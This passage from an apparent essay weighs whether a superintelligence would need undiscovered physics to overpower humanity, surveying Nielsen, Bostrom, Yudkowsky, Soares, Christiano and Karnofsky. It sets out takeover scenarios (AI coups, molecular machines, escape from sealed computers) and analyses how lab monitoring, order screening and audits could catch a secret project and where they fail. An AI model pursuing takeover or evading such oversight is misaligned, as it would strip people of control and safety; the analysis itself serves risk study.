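A harder objection is that nobody can count undiscovered dangers, and the record of past inventions doesn't help much. Suppose people have drawn 1,000 balls from the urn, none of them black, and are about to draw 1,000 more. Someone who initially thought every proportion of black balls equally likely should now put the chance of drawing at least one at about 50 per cent. Someone who was initially 99 per cent sure that the urn held none, and spread the other 1 per cent in the same way, should put it at about one in 200,000. Both have seen the same record, so nearly all of their disagreement comes from their initial assumptions. The calculation also treats the draws as random, which they wouldn't be if an agent were looking for black balls. And if an earlier ball had killed everybody, nobody would be left to record it, though devastation as Bostrom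 defines it would usually leave survivors.

Nielsen replies that we should expect detailed evidence to be missing. If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it doesn't require a superintelligence. A really convincing warning would lead people to prevent the disaster. And people who think of a plausible route are sensibly reluctant to publish it. These points explain why the evidence would be missing if the danger were real, but it would also be missing if there were no danger, so its absence can't support Nielsen's view.

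Nielsen acknowledges that he relies on intuition. In *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), he says a superintelligence would very likely find such recipes, but notes that whether people agree depends heavily on their training. In his earlier essay, he suspects that economists have little feeling for how much potential is hidden in matter, and that physicists and chemists have equally poor intuitions about scarcity. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warns of the harms of relying too much on governance.

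Nielsen also thinks it is more useful to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but couldn't threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it took a sizeable share of the world's resources. The question of vulnerability at a given time is easier to study because it concerns known technologies, what they cost and who can get them. The answer also depends on more than physics, since the same pathogen can be deadly to one population and harmless to another that is already immune.

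Even with a complete list of recipes for ruin, we would not know how large the risk from AI is. A superintelligence that controlled factories could use expensive or complicated methods that would not be on the list. A recipe for ruin would also be dangerous even if every AI were obedient, because a person could ask an AI for it. For this reason, Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power a superintelligence confers, whoever directs it.

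### Danger without new physics

Several well-known arguments for catastrophic risk don't depend on undiscovered physical effects. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, says the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence either. AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they acted together. By a rough calculation, if training a model takes 10²⁶ operations over 100 days and running one copy takes 10¹³ operations a second, the computers that trained it could run over a million copies as soon as training ended.

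MIRI's *The Problem*, as published on the institute's website, attributes the risk of human extinction to AI's ability, speed and goals. It argues that AI won't stop at the human level, that very capable systems will pursue goals persistently, and that developers don't know how to give them the right ones. On this account, people become obstacles or competitors for resources. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, people tend to die as a side effect. Neither argument requires a new physical law or an unforeseen physical effect.

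Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to develop technology far beyond ours, and their book's website says the book answers the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky presents molecular machines as a minimum for what a superintelligence could use, reasoning that it would probably think of something better. Such machines matter to his scenario partly because AIs now depend on people to run power stations and make chips, so an AI that killed everyone without a replacement for human industry would soon shut down too. Ordinary robots could also replace human industry, but more slowly. *The industrial explosion* describes how AI-directed robots could build more robots until physical limits stopped production from getting any faster.

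Christiano thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will permanently take power from people, perhaps in an abrupt coup, but he thinks they are very unlikely to do it with molecular machines. By the time an AI can build such machines and overpower humanity, he expects other AIs either to have killed people "in more boring ways" or to have greatly advanced human research. He also thinks training rewards impressive results, so an AI that could develop molecular machines would have predecessors that did something slightly less impressive in public. The warning from those predecessors might be short, since success on the DiscoverPhysics tests rose sharply with a single new GPT version.

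Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky about checking plans. He says that in almost every field, it is much easier to verify an idea than to come up with it. If so, people could often ask an AI for its plan and find the danger in it, except in cases of strong uncontainability, where they couldn't check the plan.

History offers some evidence that an agent could be dangerous without unforeseen physical exploits. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* cites Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom that in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries used modestly better ships, cannon and navigation to control sea routes and force concessions from much larger states. But a Chinese fleet drove the Portuguese off in 1521, and they seldom conquered much inland territory in Asia.

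How much of the risk depends on unforeseen exploits therefore varies with how well one thinks people could resist everything else. Suppose a hostile superintelligence exists and has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding through such exploits. If its ordinary methods succeed or fail independently of this, the totals are:

| Chance that ordinary methods succeed | Chance that it succeeds one way or another |
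|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 95% |

Proving that there are no unforeseen exploits would reduce the figures on the right to those on the left. That would greatly improve the outlook for someone who trusts our ordinary defences, but would hardly reassure someone who expects them to fail. The exploits matter most for plans that rely on isolating an AI, because a sealed computer blocks only the escape routes its designers thought of.

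### If experiments are necessary

Nuclear weapons show that knowing how to build a weapon may not be enough to build one. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, thought a crude bomb could be alarmingly simple. But Nielsen notes that the obstacle is the fissile material, which a few governments still control fairly well. When Bostrom wrote, nine states had nuclear weapons, and no non-state group was thought ever to have had one.

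If finding a physical exploit also requires experiments, governments could slow an agent down or detect its work by controlling and monitoring laboratories, equipment and materials. Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Nielsen thinks such controls are part of the best reply to his fears. He expects them to work in the short term, but doubts that institutions could keep up if a superintelligence greatly accelerated discovery.

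Experiments would also help forecasters. Nobody knows how long a superintelligence would need to think, but engineers can often say how long it takes to grow a crystal or test a material for wear. Forecasters could use these times in the estimates Epoch AI wants. Epoch AI's own example is probes that copy themselves and travel between stars, and a forecaster could at least ask how long one would take to reach the nearest star and report back.

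The chance of noticing a secret project depends on how many experiments it takes. If each outside order has a 2 per cent chance of arousing suspicion, independently of the others, a project with 200 orders has about a 98 per cent chance of being caught, and one with five orders about 10 per cent. So the methods Yudkowsky and Soares list for reducing the number of experiments would also make a project harder to detect. If nobody had foreseen the exploit, inspectors also wouldn't know which orders were suspicious. They might notice an unusual quantity or combination of materials without being able to tell what it was for.

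Automated laboratories make delay and detection less reliable. Nielsen expects robots to gather data much faster and on a much larger scale than people can, though he doesn't think they could remove every bottleneck. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also relies on faster apparatus as one way to save time.

Automation also removes the technicians who might have asked what an experiment was for. If auditors can review 100 experiments a day, they can check half of the 200 that people might run in a laboratory, but only one in 200 of the 20,000 that an automated laboratory might run. Automated equipment can record everything it does, which would help the auditors as long as the agent couldn't alter the records. The auditors could also use another AI to read all the records, but they would then have to trust that AI.

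Some experiments need no laboratory. Layzell's evolved radio and the memory-chip errors needed only ordinary electronics, which an agent that runs on computers already has and could experiment on without ordering anything.
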